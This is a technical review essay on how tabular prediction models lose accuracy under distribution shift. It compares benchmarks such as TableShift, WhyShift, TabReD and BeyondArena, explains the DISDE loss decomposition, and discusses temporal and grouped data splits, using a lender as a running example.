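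This is a sensible way to build a benchmark for robust training methods, because they can't show any benefit where there is no accuracy loss to reduce. But if a lender held out each of its states in turn and reported only the worst result, it would overstate the accuracy loss to expect in the next state it enters.

At least one gap in the benchmark may not be real. The Voting gap of −2.6 points has a standard error of 1.6, partly because the ID test set has only 520 rows. Its 95% interval, about −5.7 to +0.6, includes zero, although Gardner and colleagues list a statistically significant gap among their criteria.

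### Foundation models on three of the same tasks

TableShift came out before the current tabular foundation models. In July 2026, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues tested nine of these models on HELOC, Childhood Lead and Voting (*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*). The nine were four versions of TabPFN, two of TabICL, and Mitra, LimiX and TabFM. They gave each model the training rows as context, kept the default settings, and repeated each run with five random seeds.

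Their score was ROC AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random positive case than to a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A model that gives everyone the same answer scores 0.5 in any population, so these gaps cannot be compared with TableShift's accuracy gaps.

Loza and colleagues report gaps between −0.003 and −0.060. The losses were largest on Childhood Lead and smallest on Voting. On HELOC, all nine models scored between 0.70 and 0.74 on in-distribution (ID) rows but differed more on out-of-distribution (OOD) rows. The two TabICL versions did best on the OOD rows, and Mitra lost the most.

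Even the largest of these gaps could be partly chance. The ID test set for HELOC has 278 rows, about 71 of them positive, and the one for Childhood Lead has 1,476 rows, about 43 of them positive. With so few positive cases, the standard error of the ID score is 0.03 to 0.04 on either task by a standard approximation, so a gap of −0.060 is at most about two standard errors from zero. Repeating the runs with five seeds doesn't reduce this error, because every run uses the same test rows. The nine models share those rows too, so their lower scores on the OOD rows are not nine independent confirmations of a gap.

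The comparison between models has gaps too. TabFM and LimiX have no Voting results because they needed too much memory. Mitra accepts at most 10,000 training rows, fewer than Childhood Lead and Voting provide, so it had less data than most other models. The Voting table has 37,548 training rows, nine times as many as TableShift's version, so its results can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. Loza and colleagues write that no model did as well on OOD rows as on ID rows, but elsewhere they report that a few did slightly better on OOD rows.

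Loza and colleagues conclude that pretraining on real tables doesn't make a model more robust. The mean gap was −0.019 for the models they class as pretrained on real data, −0.015 for the "mixed" group and −0.012 for the "synthetic" group. But they wrongly count TabFM as pretrained on real data. Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues (2026) state in *TabFM* that they trained it entirely on synthetic tables, and Loza and colleagues describe it that way themselves elsewhere in their paper.

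They also put all four TabPFN versions in the real group, but *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), a review, describes TabPFNv2 as pretrained on synthetic data. Its developers made a separate model, Real-TabPFN, by training TabPFNv2 further on real tables. Prior Labs also used synthetic tables for the later TabPFN-3.5. Mitra, the "mixed" model, combines two kinds of synthetic table. Real pretraining may make no difference to robustness, but these three averages are not evidence either way.

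### Shifts that do little harm

A collection that includes harmless shifts gives a more varied picture. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, were developing an alarm for tabular foundation models. A good alarm has to stay silent when a shift does no damage, so they needed examples of both kinds. They used TabPFN v2.5 and TabICL v2, and seven of their 14 shifts came from ordinary tables (the others came from images and text that a neural network had converted into columns):

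| Table | Change in accuracy from ID to OOD rows (points) |
|---|---|
| Adult income | +9.4 |
| Diabetes readmission | +2.3 |
| Credit default | −2.8 |
| Census income (Folktables) | −3.1 |
| Bank marketing | −4.4 |
| Heart disease | −15.6 |
| Forest cover type | −83.5 |

Accuracy rose on two of the seven tables. One of them involves predicting whether diabetic patients will be readmitted, the same kind of prediction on which TableShift's boosted trees lost 5.9 points. On forest cover, accuracy fell by 83.5 points, so the model was right on at most 16.5% of the OOD rows.

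Nguyen and colleagues call a shift harmful if it lowers accuracy by more than 4.8 points, a threshold they derived from the number of test rows. By that rule, five of the seven shifts are benign. The threshold only separates clear losses from possible chance results, so it doesn't show which losses matter in practice. A lender might care a great deal about a 2.8-point drop in predicting default. The seven tables also aren't a random sample of real deployments, so the share of benign shifts is no better as a general estimate than TableShift's average.

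Tabular models can also lose little accuracy when moved between US states. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) tests TabPFN in Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan. Its accuracy averaged 79.6% when the context rows and test rows came from the same state, and 78.2% when the context rows came from one of the other states, a loss of 1.5 points before rounding.

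Results for individual pairs of states vary considerably around that average. On test rows from Massachusetts, using context from Arizona instead of Massachusetts reduced accuracy by 5.1 points. On test rows from Michigan, context from Massachusetts gave accuracy 2.0 points higher than context from Michigan. Accuracy differed even more between groups within a state, which the average loss between states doesn't measure. In Arizona, with local context, TabPFN was 78.2% accurate overall but only 59.9% accurate for the group with the lowest accuracy.

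### Shifts that researchers construct

Researchers can't control how far apart the training and test rows are when they use naturally occurring populations. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) created shifts by cutting holes in 40 tables with numerical outcomes. In the loan table, a hole might contain every applicant with an income between $60,000 and $80,000 who asks for $10,000 to $15,000. The model trains on everyone outside the hole and is tested on those inside it. An automated search adjusted the holes step by step to make the outcomes inside them harder for models to predict.

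Dimitriadis and colleagues compared LightGBM with a model that adds up smooth curves, one for each column, and smooth surfaces for pairs of columns. The smooth model lost significantly less accuracy between ID and OOD rows (p = 0.006). This fits how the models work, because a tree's prediction is flat between thresholds. Inside a hole, a tree can only extend the values it learned at the edges, whereas a smooth curve can continue a trend across it.

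The result doesn't contradict TableShift's finding about boosted trees. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared only two models and tested only one kind of shift, in which the test rows come from an empty region but the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. The result may also depend on which models guided the search, because the holes that are hardest for one type of model may not be the hardest for another.

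*Are Tabular Foundation Models Robust to Realistic Query Distribution Shifts* alters the rows to be predicted but leaves the labelled context rows unchanged. Perciballi, Fall and colleagues (June 2026) used six tables of gut bacteria data. Each row is a person and each column is the share of one species in that person's sample, so every row adds up to 1. Most cells are zero, either because the species is absent or because the laboratory failed to detect it. The models predicted whether each person had a disease such as cirrhosis or type 2 diabetes.

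Perciballi and colleagues first identified the species that best predicted the disease and protected them from direct changes. They then altered the other columns in one of three ways, each at several strengths, and rescaled the rows so that they again added up to 1:

- They removed the most abundant species, up to half of all columns, to imitate a laboratory that doesn't record them.
- They turned small values into zeros, to imitate a less sensitive measurement.
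- They replaced zeros with values that the same species had in other people, to imitate a more sensitive one.

Filling in zeros hurt performance the most, and no model improved. TabDPT, a foundation model, lost up to 32 points of ROC AUC (on a scale from 0 to 100). TabICL and another foundation model, ContextTab, also had many significant losses, while TabPFN, XGBoost and a random forest (an average of many separately trained trees) had fewer. The changes affected many individual diagnoses. Even XGBoost, the most stable model overall, changed 15% to 25% of its predictions on two of the tables.

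The other two alterations sometimes raised scores. Adding zeros raised TabDPT's score by up to 19.7 points on a table of women with and without diabetes, but lowered ContextTab's by up to 12.1 points on the obesity table. Removing abundant species usually had little effect, though on the diabetes table it raised the random forest's score by an average of 7.4 points and XGBoost's by 5.9.

Unlike Loza and colleagues, Perciballi and colleagues included foundation models pretrained on real tables, TabDPT and ContextTab. They describe TabPFN and TabICL as pretrained on synthetic tables. The losses showed no simple pattern by type of pretraining. Filled-in zeros harmed TabDPT most, but TabICL had more significant losses than ContextTab. TabDPT handles at most 100 columns, and these tables have 381 to 572, so the software had to compress them first, which may have contributed to TabDPT's losses.

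The exact figures may be unreliable because the tables cover only 54 to 344 people, and one table has about five people from the smaller class in each test set. Perciballi and colleagues also note that a species the laboratory missed would usually be present in small amounts, whereas their method can insert large amounts.

The informative species were also only partly protected. Rescaling changes the values in the protected columns too. Perciballi and colleagues stopped adding species to the protected list once removing the listed species lowered a random forest's ROC AUC by more than 0.03, so the unprotected species may still have held much of the information about the disease, and altering them could have destroyed useful evidence. But XGBoost and the random forest received the same altered rows and lost far less than TabDPT when zeros were filled in, so missing evidence is unlikely to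 explain all of the damage.

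## What kind of change causes the loss, and does higher ordinary accuracy protect against it?

A lender whose model loses ten points of accuracy in Florida needs to know why. If Florida simply has more of the applicants who were always hard to predict, the lender's existing loan data may still contain what the model needs. If the same kind of applicant defaults at a different rate there, it probably doesn't. The WhyShift paper (Liu et al.) and the TableShift paper (Gardner et al.) disagree about which kind of change is more common in tabular data, and about whether the model that scores best on data like its training data will also score best on shifted data.

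### How a missing column produces concept shift

Suppose that 40% of borrowers at struggling firms default, compared with 5% of borrowers at healthy firms, and that both rates are the same in every state. The loan table has no column for the employer's finances. Among applicants with one particular row of recorded values, one in ten works for a struggling firm in Ohio and four in ten do in Florida. The default rate for that row is then 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 5% = 8.5% in Ohio, and 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 5% = 19% in Florida. In general, if C is the unrecorded cause,

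P(Y|X) = sum over c of P(Y|X, C = c) · P(C = c|X).

The first factor is the same in both states and only the second differs. But for a model that receives only X, this is a concept shift, because the same row now has more than twice the risk. If the lender added a column for the employer's finances, the same move to Florida would be a covariate shift. The kind of shift therefore depends on both what the table records and what changed in the world.

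Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, created an example of this by deliberately leaving education out of a model that used US census data to predict whether a person has a job. Trained in West Virginia, the model was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. Adding education and retraining on West Virginia data alone raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. Liu and colleagues found a naturally occurring example, in which part of the loss from using a Californian model to predict incomes in Puerto Rico came from a missing column for English proficiency.

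### Splitting a loss into three parts

Cai and colleagues' diagnostic method, DISDE ("distribution shift decomposition"), takes a trained model and labelled rows from a source population P and a target population Q. The target needs enough labels to test the model, but fewer than would be needed to train a new one.

Let R_P(x) be the model's expected loss on source rows with input x, and R_Q(x) the same for target rows. These are error rates if the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. E_P, E_Q and E_S denote averages over the inputs of populations P, Q and S. The overall error is E_P R_P in the source and E_Q R_Q in the target, and their difference is the shift gap in accuracy with its sign reversed.

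Both the mix of inputs and the error at each input may have changed. To separate the two, Cai and colleagues introduce a third mix of inputs, S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both populations:

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

where p, q and s are the densities of the three mixes. If an input never occurs in one of the populations, its density in S is zero. Adding and subtracting the model's average error on this shared mix gives

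E_Q R_Q − E_P R_P = (E_S R_P − E_P R_P) + E_S(R_Q − R_P) + (E_Q R_Q − E_S R_Q).

Everything added on the right cancels, so the equation always holds. Its parts have the following meanings:

- E_S R_P − E_P R_P is a covariate-shift term. It keeps the source's error rates and changes the mix, so it is large if the inputs the populations share were already difficult in the source.
- E_S(R_Q − R_P) is the concept-shift term. It keeps the mix fixed and changes the error rates.
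- E_Q R_Q − E_S R_Q is another covariate-shift term, this time with the target's error rates. It is large if the model does badly on inputs that are common in the target but were rare or absent in training.

Suppose old applicants make up 20% of a lender's source population and 50% of the target. The model's error rate for young applicants is 0.1 in both populations, while its error rate for old applicants is 0.2 in the source and 0.4 in the target. The unscaled density of S is 0.8 × 0.5 / 1.3 = 0.308 for the young and 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.143 for the old. Dividing each by their sum makes S 68.3% young and 31.7% old.

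| Mix of applicants | Error rates | Young | Old | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Source | 80% | 20% | 0.120 |
| Shared | Source | 68.3% | 31.7% | 0.132 |
| Shared | Target | 68.3% | 31.7% | 0.195 |
| Target | Target | 50% | 50% | 0.250 |

Accuracy falls by 13 points from the first line of the table to the last. Concept shift accounts for about 6.3 points (49%) of the loss, and the two covariate-shift terms account for about 1.2 and 5.5 points.

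Real tables have too many columns to sort rows into groups like this. Cai and colleagues instead train a second model, a domain classifier, to predict from the inputs alone which population a row came from. If it trains on equally many rows from each population, a source row's weight is the predicted probability that it came from the target, and a target row's weight is the predicted probability that it came from the source. The formula includes a correction for unequal numbers. In the example, the probability of coming from the target is 71% for an old applicant and 38% for a young one, so old source rows get almost twice the weight of young ones. The weighted rows are then used in place of a sample from S.

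To check DISDE, Cai and colleagues created shifts whose causes they knew. They trained an employment model only on people aged up to 25 and tested it on the general population. DISDE correctly attributed most of the loss to inputs that were rare or absent in training. When the training data included all ages but too many young people, DISDE attributed more of the loss to familiar but difficult inputs. In that case, reweighting the existing training rows raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%.

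### Where the split is uncertain

DISDE can't compare the two populations on inputs that only one of them contains. If the lender in the example had no old applicants in its source, S would consist entirely of young applicants. Their error rate is the same in both places, so the concept-shift term would be zero and the whole loss, now 0.15, would count as covariate shift. Old applicants may default for different reasons in the new state, but DISDE couldn't detect this without old applicants in the source.

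A weak domain classifier causes the opposite mistake. If it can't separate the populations and gives every row the same probability, the weights change nothing, and the method attributes the whole loss to concept shift even if only the mix has changed.

The choice of S also affects the concept-shift share, although Cai and colleagues considered two other definitions and found that their qualitative conclusions were not very sensitive to it. In the example, a density proportional to the smaller of p and q lowers the share from 49% to 44%. Their other alternative, p + q wherever the two densities aren't too different, can raise it to 54%. This would not change what the lender should do, but it would mean that concept shift caused most of the loss.

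The second covariate-shift term also includes some concept shift, because it uses the target's error rates. If the error rate for old applicants had stayed at 0.2, this term would have been 0.018 instead of 0.055. A lender that compared error rates on the target's mix of applicants would attribute 0.10 of the 0.13 to concept shift. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that using the source's error rates for one part of the covariate shift and the target's for the other is somewhat arbitrary.

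### WhyShift's case for concept shift

Liu and colleagues applied DISDE to seven settings built from five datasets, three from the US census and two on traffic. They compared 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations, each a method with one combination of tuning choices. They then decomposed the loss of the best XGBoost model for each pair of source and target. The pairs they examined most closely are below.

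| Prediction task | Source → target | Shift gap (points) | Share due to concept shift | R² of OOD on ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | California → Puerto Rico | −10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moved home in the past year | Mississippi → Hawaii | −8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York → Bogotá | −16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | −16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
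| Severe road accident | California → Oregon | −21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | −6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income over $50,000 | Mostly younger → mostly older Californians | −11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues found little natural covariate shift between places, so they created the last pair artificially by sampling residents of one state with different age distributions in the source and target. The resulting loss of 11.2 points shows that covariate shift alone can substantially reduce performance.

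The settings contain 169 source-target pairs, because a model trained in California, for example, can be tested in each of the other states. The published paper gives two figures for how often concept shift dominates. In the introduction, Liu and colleagues report that it does so in 80% of 169 pairs that lost more than 8 points. In the appendix, where they define the measure, 169 is the total number of pairs, and the percentages cover only those that lost more than 8 points. Concept shift accounts for more than half of the loss in 87.2% of these pairs and more than 60% of it in 70.2%. Fewer than 169 pairs must have lost that much, since no whole number out of 169 gives 87.2%. The smallest group that fits both percentages is 47 pairs, with 41 above the 50% threshold and 33 above the 60% threshold.

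By either figure, concept shift caused most of the large losses in this collection. But 150 of the 169 pairs come from three census settings, each with a single source state, so they amount to far fewer than 150 independent findings. Nearly all the pairs also compare different places, where unrecorded conditions such as wages and laws are likely to differ. When Liu and colleagues instead divided familiar tables by sex and race, a model trained on the largest group did almost as well on the smallest group as a model trained for that group, which suggests little concept shift.

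*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) expands the same study. Its August 2025 revision covers eight datasets, 172 pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations, and concept shift is still the most common kind. The expanded study comes from the same team and has only three more pairs, so it adds little independent support for that result.

### TableShift's pointer to covariate shift

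Gardner and colleagues suggest instead that the part of TableShift's gaps that ordinary accuracy and label shift don't explain may come mainly from covariate shift. They call this exploratory and ask for further analysis.

Gardner and colleagues measured covariate shift as a distance between the two sets of test rows. For concept shift, they ran both sets through a trained neural network and measured how far apart the network's internal values were. Across the 15 tasks, the two measures had a correlation of 0.99, close to a perfect linear relationship. They took this as a sign that changes in the model's output follow changes in the inputs.

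The evidence is weak. The measure of concept shift doesn't use the outcomes, so it can't detect a change in the outcome expected for a given input. It is a second measure of how far the inputs moved, so the two measures should be expected to agree. The 0.99 also depends almost entirely on the two intensive care tasks, where both measures are above 40 billion. No other task exceeds 14 million on either measure. Neither measure was clearly related to the size of the shift gap.

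TableShift's better-supported finding, that gaps are larger where label shift is larger, is compatible with WhyShift's. Liu and colleagues report that 41% of the Californians in their income data earn over $50,000 but only 11% of the Puerto Ricans do, although the two populations have similar proportions of each sex and race. That is a large label shift, and DISDE attributes 89% of the model's loss on this pair to concept shift. If the same kind of person earns less in the new place, P(Y|X) changes, and P(Y) usually does too. Cai and colleagues note that DISDE also works with the label in place of the inputs, so researchers could apply both versions to the TableShift tasks instead of inferring causes from correlations.

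### Does the best model at home stay the best?

Gardner and colleagues plotted OOD accuracy against ID accuracy for every method on every task and found a correlation of 0.81. They conclude that improving a tabular model's ID accuracy is likely to improve its OOD accuracy too. Researchers had already seen this correlation in image models and named it "accuracy on the line".

WhyShift plots each source-target pair separately, with one point per configuration, and finds that the points often don't fall near a straight line. R², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that a straight line accounts for, ranged from 0.04 to 0.84. TableShift's correlation of 0.81 corresponds to an R² of 0.66, which is within that range.

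Liu and colleagues attribute the weak lines to concept shift. This makes sense, because a model that captures the habits of Ohio borrowers more exactly gains nothing in Florida if people there behave differently. In their table of pairs, the two with the least concept shift have the strongest lines, but the other five don't follow the pattern. Of those five, the taxi pair has the strongest line even though concept shift causes its whole loss, and the accident pair has the weakest even though concept shift causes only 60% of its loss. Seven pairs, one of them artificial, are too few to show that concept shift weakens the line.

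### How pooling tasks creates a line

Some of the disagreement comes from the way Gardner and colleagues combined their tasks. The invented figures below are for three models on two tasks, one easy and one hard:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, ID accuracy | 95% | 94% | 93% |
| Fraud, OOD accuracy | 88% | 89% | 90% |
| Default, ID accuracy | 70% | 69% | 68% |
| Default, OOD accuracy | 60% | 61% | 62% |

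On each task, the model with the highest ID accuracy has the lowest OOD accuracy, and the correlation between the two accuracies is −1. Pooling all six points across the tasks gives a correlation of +0.99, because every model does better on fraud than on default in both populations. A lender that relied on the pooled correlation would choose the model with the highest ID accuracy, which is the least accurate model in the new state on both tasks.

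TableShift's tasks differ in difficulty in this way, partly because some outcomes are more common than others. In the Unemployment task, always predicting that a person has a job is right for 96.6% of ID rows and 94.8% of OOD rows. In the readmission task, always predicting that a patient will not be readmitted is right for 58.4% of ID rows and 50.6% of OOD rows. A rule that ignores all features and always predicts each task's more common ID label has ID and OOD accuracies with a correlation of 0.84 across the 15 tasks, based on the label shares that Gardner and colleagues report. That is slightly higher than the 0.81 they found for real models.

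Their regression has a similar weakness. Gardner and colleagues report that ID accuracy and label shift together explain 99% of the variance in OOD accuracy. CatBoost's results on the 15 tasks give an R² of 0.992 without an intercept but only 0.74 with one. Without an intercept, the usual R² formula measures errors against a prediction of zero accuracy, so predicting an OOD accuracy of 77.7% for every task would already score 0.97. Gardner and colleagues don't say whether they included an intercept, but leaving it out would explain why their figure is so high.

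To compare TableShift with WhyShift, it is better to look at one task at a time. From the accuracies that Gardner and colleagues list, the correlation between methods is:

| TableShift task | Methods | Correlation of ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Public Health Insurance | 11 | 0.97 |
| College Scorecard | 19 | 0.92 |
| ASSISTments | 11 | 0.45 |
| HELOC | 12 | −0.02 |

The figure for Public Health Insurance falls to 0.71 after excluding one robust training method that did far worse than the others. Childhood Lead shows no meaningful correlation because all the methods scored nearly the same. On HELOC, a neural network called ResNet was the most accurate method on ID rows but was 15 points less accurate than CatBoost on OOD rows.

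Measured this way, the two benchmarks largely agree. Correlations range from about 0.19 to 0.92 across WhyShift's seven pairs and from −0.02 to 0.97 across these four TableShift tasks. The comparison is rough because each TableShift figure is based on a few tuned models, whereas WhyShift's plots also include thousands of poorly tuned configurations. But in both benchmarks, ID accuracy is a good guide to the best OOD model under some shifts and useless under others. The pooled correlation of 0.81 mostly reflects that some tasks are easier than others in both populations, which doesn't help a lender choose a model for a single task.

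### A higher score is not a smaller loss

Even where OOD accuracy rises linearly with ID accuracy, a more accurate model may lose just as much under shift as a less accurate one. If each extra point of ID accuracy brings one extra point of OOD accuracy, the better model scores higher on both, but the gap between them stays the same. Liu and colleagues found roughly this for tree ensembles, which were competitive on the target in six of their seven settings but lost about as much accuracy as other methods. They suggest the trees may simply have fitted the source better.

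The relation is steeper on College Scorecard, where each extra point of ID accuracy across the 19 methods goes with about 1.8 extra points of OOD accuracy. The more accurate models therefore also have smaller gaps between ID and OOD accuracy.

Recent work hasn't settled whether OOD performance tracks ID performance. Loza and colleagues write that the relation extends to tabular foundation models, but they judged this from plots of three TableShift tasks and do not report a correlation coefficient. On Voting, all but one of the models they could run had ID scores between 0.88 and 0.90, too narrow a range to show much of a linear trend. On HELOC, the two TabICL models that did best on OOD rows had only moderate ID scores, which is evidence against a close relation. They also conclude that the models with higher ID scores did not have smaller gaps between ID and OOD performance.

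*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2026) argues that many popular benchmarks show accuracy on the line because the test data researchers chose contain no shifts that make spurious correlations harmful. Spurious correlations are patterns that help prediction in the training data but don't hold elsewhere. For example, if an Ohio branch gives a discount code only to customers it already trusts, the code predicts repayment, and a model that uses it will be more accurate in Ohio. If the Florida branch gives the code to everyone, the same model will be less accurate there than one that ignores the code. Gardner and colleagues selected TableShift's tasks because tuned models lost accuracy on them. They did not require the more accurate models to lose the most, so their procedure doesn't ensure that TableShift includes harmful shifts of this kind.

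## What happens when test rows come from later dates, new groups or with different columns?

A lender can prepare before opening in a new state, but almost every model in use also faces three unplanned changes: time passes, new customers and branches appear, and columns go missing. To measure how much each change hurts performance, researchers hold back the newest rows or whole groups for testing, or delete columns from the test data.

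### Temporal and grouped splits

*Beyond IID* describes two fraud analysts. One of them, Alice, investigates past fraud and can test on a random sample of transactions. The transactions must be exchangeable but need not be independent. Exchangeable means that swapping rows between the training and test sets would not change the rows' joint distribution.

Bob has to stop new fraud, so he needs a temporal split, in which every test row is later than every training row. With a random split, his model could learn from frauds committed in the same week as each test transaction, and its score would be too high. A temporal split would make Alice's score too low, because her model never has to predict the future.

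A grouped split puts all the rows of a group, such as a customer or a hospital, in either the training set or the test set. In some tables, every row of a group has the same label. If a bank labels whole customers as fraudulent, all of a fraudster's transactions carry that label, and after a random split a model could succeed just by recognising customers it saw in training. In other tables, such as loans from several branches, each row has its own label, and the aim is to predict well at a branch that is absent from training.

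The lender might need any of these splits:

| What the lender wants to know | Split | Test rows |
|---|---|---|
| Which loans in an old, partly labelled file went bad | Random | Any loans from the same file |
| Which of next year's loans will go bad | Temporal | Loans made after all the training loans |
| Which loans at a new branch will go bad | Grouped | All loans from branches left out of training |

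In real use, these shifts often occur together. Rows from a branch that opens next year will come from both a new group and a later date, and a temporal split does not remove the differences between branches.

### What changes when the test rows are later

Rubachev and colleagues built the TabReD benchmark from eight industrial datasets, which cover house prices, insurance sales, shop discounts, loan defaults, restaurant cooking times, grocery deliveries, road travel times and temperatures. They first split each dataset by date into training, validation and test rows, then split it again at random into sets of the same sizes. The table gives each method's average improvement over a plain neural network on each kind of split.

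| Method | Random split | Temporal split |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | +2.02% | +0.91% |
| Several MLP-PLR networks, averaged | +0.96% | +1.28% |
| TabR | +0.60% | −2.78% |
| MLP-PLR | +0.47% | +0.61% |
| Several plain networks, averaged | +0.28% | +0.67% |
| Plain network with a longer training recipe | −0.47% | −1.98% |

MLP-PLR is a plain neural network that first expands each number into several learned values, while TabR is a neural network that finds similar training rows and uses their outcomes. When the test rows come from later dates, XGBoost drops from first place to second and TabR drops from third place to last.

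Rubachev and colleagues suspect that boosted trees do well on random splits partly by exploiting leaks across time. Suppose a lender charged an unusual interest rate in one month, and many of that month's borrowers defaulted. After a random split, a tree can identify the month by its interest rate, learn its default rate from the training loans and apply that rate to that month's test loans. After a temporal split, the model has no labelled loans from the months it must predict. TabR has a related problem, because the old cases it looks up help only if they still resemble the new ones.

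With only eight datasets, a single one can change the average a lot. On the temporal split, TabR's error was about 12% higher than the plain network's for house prices and about 5% lower for temperatures. Shuffling changes the test rows as well as the training rows, so a lower score on the temporal split may partly mean that the later rows are harder to predict. This is less of a concern when ranking the models, since they are all tested on the same rows.

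Boosted trees remained a good choice under temporal splits. XGBoost had an average rank of 2.9 over the eight datasets, LightGBM 3.1 and CatBoost 3.4, and only the averaged MLP-PLR networks did better, at 2.4. On loan defaults, the three tree models ranked in the top three. On shop discounts, their ROC AUC scores were 0.56 to 0.58, below the plain network's 0.60.

A model also does not always get steadily worse as its training data age. On house prices and insurance sales, errors grew over the test period. On cooking times, they rose and fell with the time of day. On loan defaults, they shrank, which can happen if the outcomes become easier to predict. Rubachev and colleagues point out that shift may still make predictions worse in such a case, because a model trained on rows from the later period might have done better. A lender that watches only its error rate could miss this harm.

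### Why the newest rows should go into training

Some of the drop in performance on later rows comes from how researchers split their labelled data. Most methods need validation rows to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and TabReD uses the newest labelled rows for this. A lender with loans from 2019 to 2024 would train on 2019 to 2023, validate on 2024 and predict 2025, so its model would learn nothing directly from the 2024 loans.

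Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, kept TabReD's test rows, which are later than all the others, and changed only the split of the earlier rows into training and validation. Splitting those rows at random improved test scores by an average of 2.17% over 11 methods. This doesn't contradict Rubachev and colleagues, whose random split also mixed the test rows with the others.

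Cai and Ye traced the gain to two causes, using three networks: MLP-PLR, ModernNCA (which, like TabR, predicts from similar training rows) and TabM (which averages the predictions of several networks within one model).

- **Training lag** is the time between the last training row and the first test row. Moving the training rows closer to the test period, with the same validation and test rows, improved scores by 1.62% on average. ModernNCA gained the most, 2.19%.
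- **Validation bias** arises when the validation rows are much closer in time to the training rows than the test rows are. The validation score then favours settings that suit the near future over those that suit the test period. Reducing this mismatch, with the same training and test rows, improved scores by 0.59%. TabM gained 0.83%.

The newest rows can't serve for both training and validation, so Cai and Ye train on them and validate on older rows. Under their split, the lender would train on 2020 to 2024 and validate on 2019. The validation rows can be older because they only have to differ from the training rows about as much as the test rows will. In a separate comparison, validating on older rows instead of newer ones lowered performance by 0.91%, less than the 1.62% gained by removing the lag.

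The complete split improved scores by 2.18%, almost exactly as much as the random split, and its scores varied less between repeated runs. Compared with TabReD's own split, the complete split increased the spread of scores between runs by 17% on average, while the random split increased it by 154%. Much of the random split's average comes from LightGBM and XGBoost, with increases of 616% and 456%. The median increase was 9% for the complete split and 75% for the random split.

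The method relies on the data changing at a similar pace throughout. If a recession began in 2024, loans from 2019 would be a poor guide to how well the model would do in 2025. Cai and Ye found that results depended heavily on the dataset, mainly because some tables have many more rows from some periods than from others. They also developed and tested the split on the same eight datasets, so the gain may be smaller on others.

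They tried giving the models the date as well. Adding it as a single number made scores slightly worse (−0.05%), and so did splitting it into year, month, day, hour, minute and second (−0.39%). Dates in the test period lie beyond any in training, so a model has no examples of what such values mean. Weekdays and seasons do come round again. Cai and Ye therefore replaced the date t with waves

sin(2πkt/T) and cos(2πkt/T), for k = 1, 2, 3, …,

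where the period T is a year, a month, a week or a day, and optionally added a straight-line trend. This improved scores by 0.54% on average over three networks. The plain network gained 1.31%, ModernNCA 0.30% and MLP-PLR almost nothing.

### Large tables and new groups

TabReD has only large industrial tables, no grouped splits and no foundation models among its methods. BeyondArena, the June 2026 benchmark from *Beyond IID*, fills these gaps. On its 142 datasets, it compares three tabular foundation models (TabPFN-2.6, TabICLv2 and TabDPT) with eight conventional models, including the three kinds of boosted trees and two strong neural networks, RealMLP and TabM. The benchmark tried 25 random combinations of settings for each conventional model and could average the predictions from several of them. It ran the foundation models without tuning.

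The benchmark ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess. A model's rating depends on how often it beats the others, and a default XGBoost model has a rating of 1,000. On the usual chess scale, a model that is d points ahead should win a share

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of its comparisons, which is 64% for a lead of 100 points.

Foundation models led on tables with up to 10,000 training rows and on randomly split data. They significantly outperformed all the other models on half of the datasets, matched the best of them on another fifth, and clearly lost on the remaining 42. Tuned conventional models did better overall on each of the temporal, grouped and large categories of datasets.

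However, 57% of the temporal datasets have over 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others. TabPFN-2.6 and TabDPT did not run on tables of that size, so the benchmark gave them the score of a default random forest. A foundation model could therefore do badly on the temporal datasets because of their size rather than because their test rows come from later dates.

To separate these effects, Purucker and the other benchmark developers fitted a linear model to predict the best foundation model's rank on each dataset from the kind of split, the number of rows and columns, and the types of feature. The only significant properties were having more than 100,000 training rows and having a grouped split. The substituted scores don't fully explain the size effect, because TabICLv2 and the newer TabPFN-3 can both run on large tables and still fell far behind on the 22 largest datasets.

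*Beyond IID* found no temporal effect, but its analysis could easily have missed a moderate one. Its percentages imply that the benchmark has 21 or 23 temporal datasets, of which only nine or ten have 100,000 training rows or fewer. The analysis also looks at how foundation models rank against other models, and all the models could lose accuracy on later rows without their ranks changing.

### A newer model narrows the gap

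In September 2026, Prior Labs released TabPFN-3.5, which ranks first overall on BeyondArena. To address weaknesses that the benchmark had exposed, the developers changed the artificial training tables so that more of them had many columns, categorical columns with many distinct values, or test rows from a different group than the training rows.

Tuned neural networks remain ahead on the grouped, temporal and large datasets, but on tables with at most 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best conventional models on both grouped and temporal data. Some of these subsets have wide confidence intervals, so small differences in rating mean little.

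The result on grouped data also depends on a departure from the benchmark's procedure. Where each row has its own label, BeyondArena removes the column that identifies the group, so that models can't simply memorise groups. Prior Labs gave this column back to the TabPFN models. It made a considerable difference to TabPFN-3.5:

| Grouped datasets | Without the group column | With the group column |
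|---|---|---|
| Up to 100,000 rows | 1,240 Elo, 6th place | 1,288 Elo, 1st place |
| All sizes | 1,187 Elo, 9th place | 1,267 Elo, 4th place |

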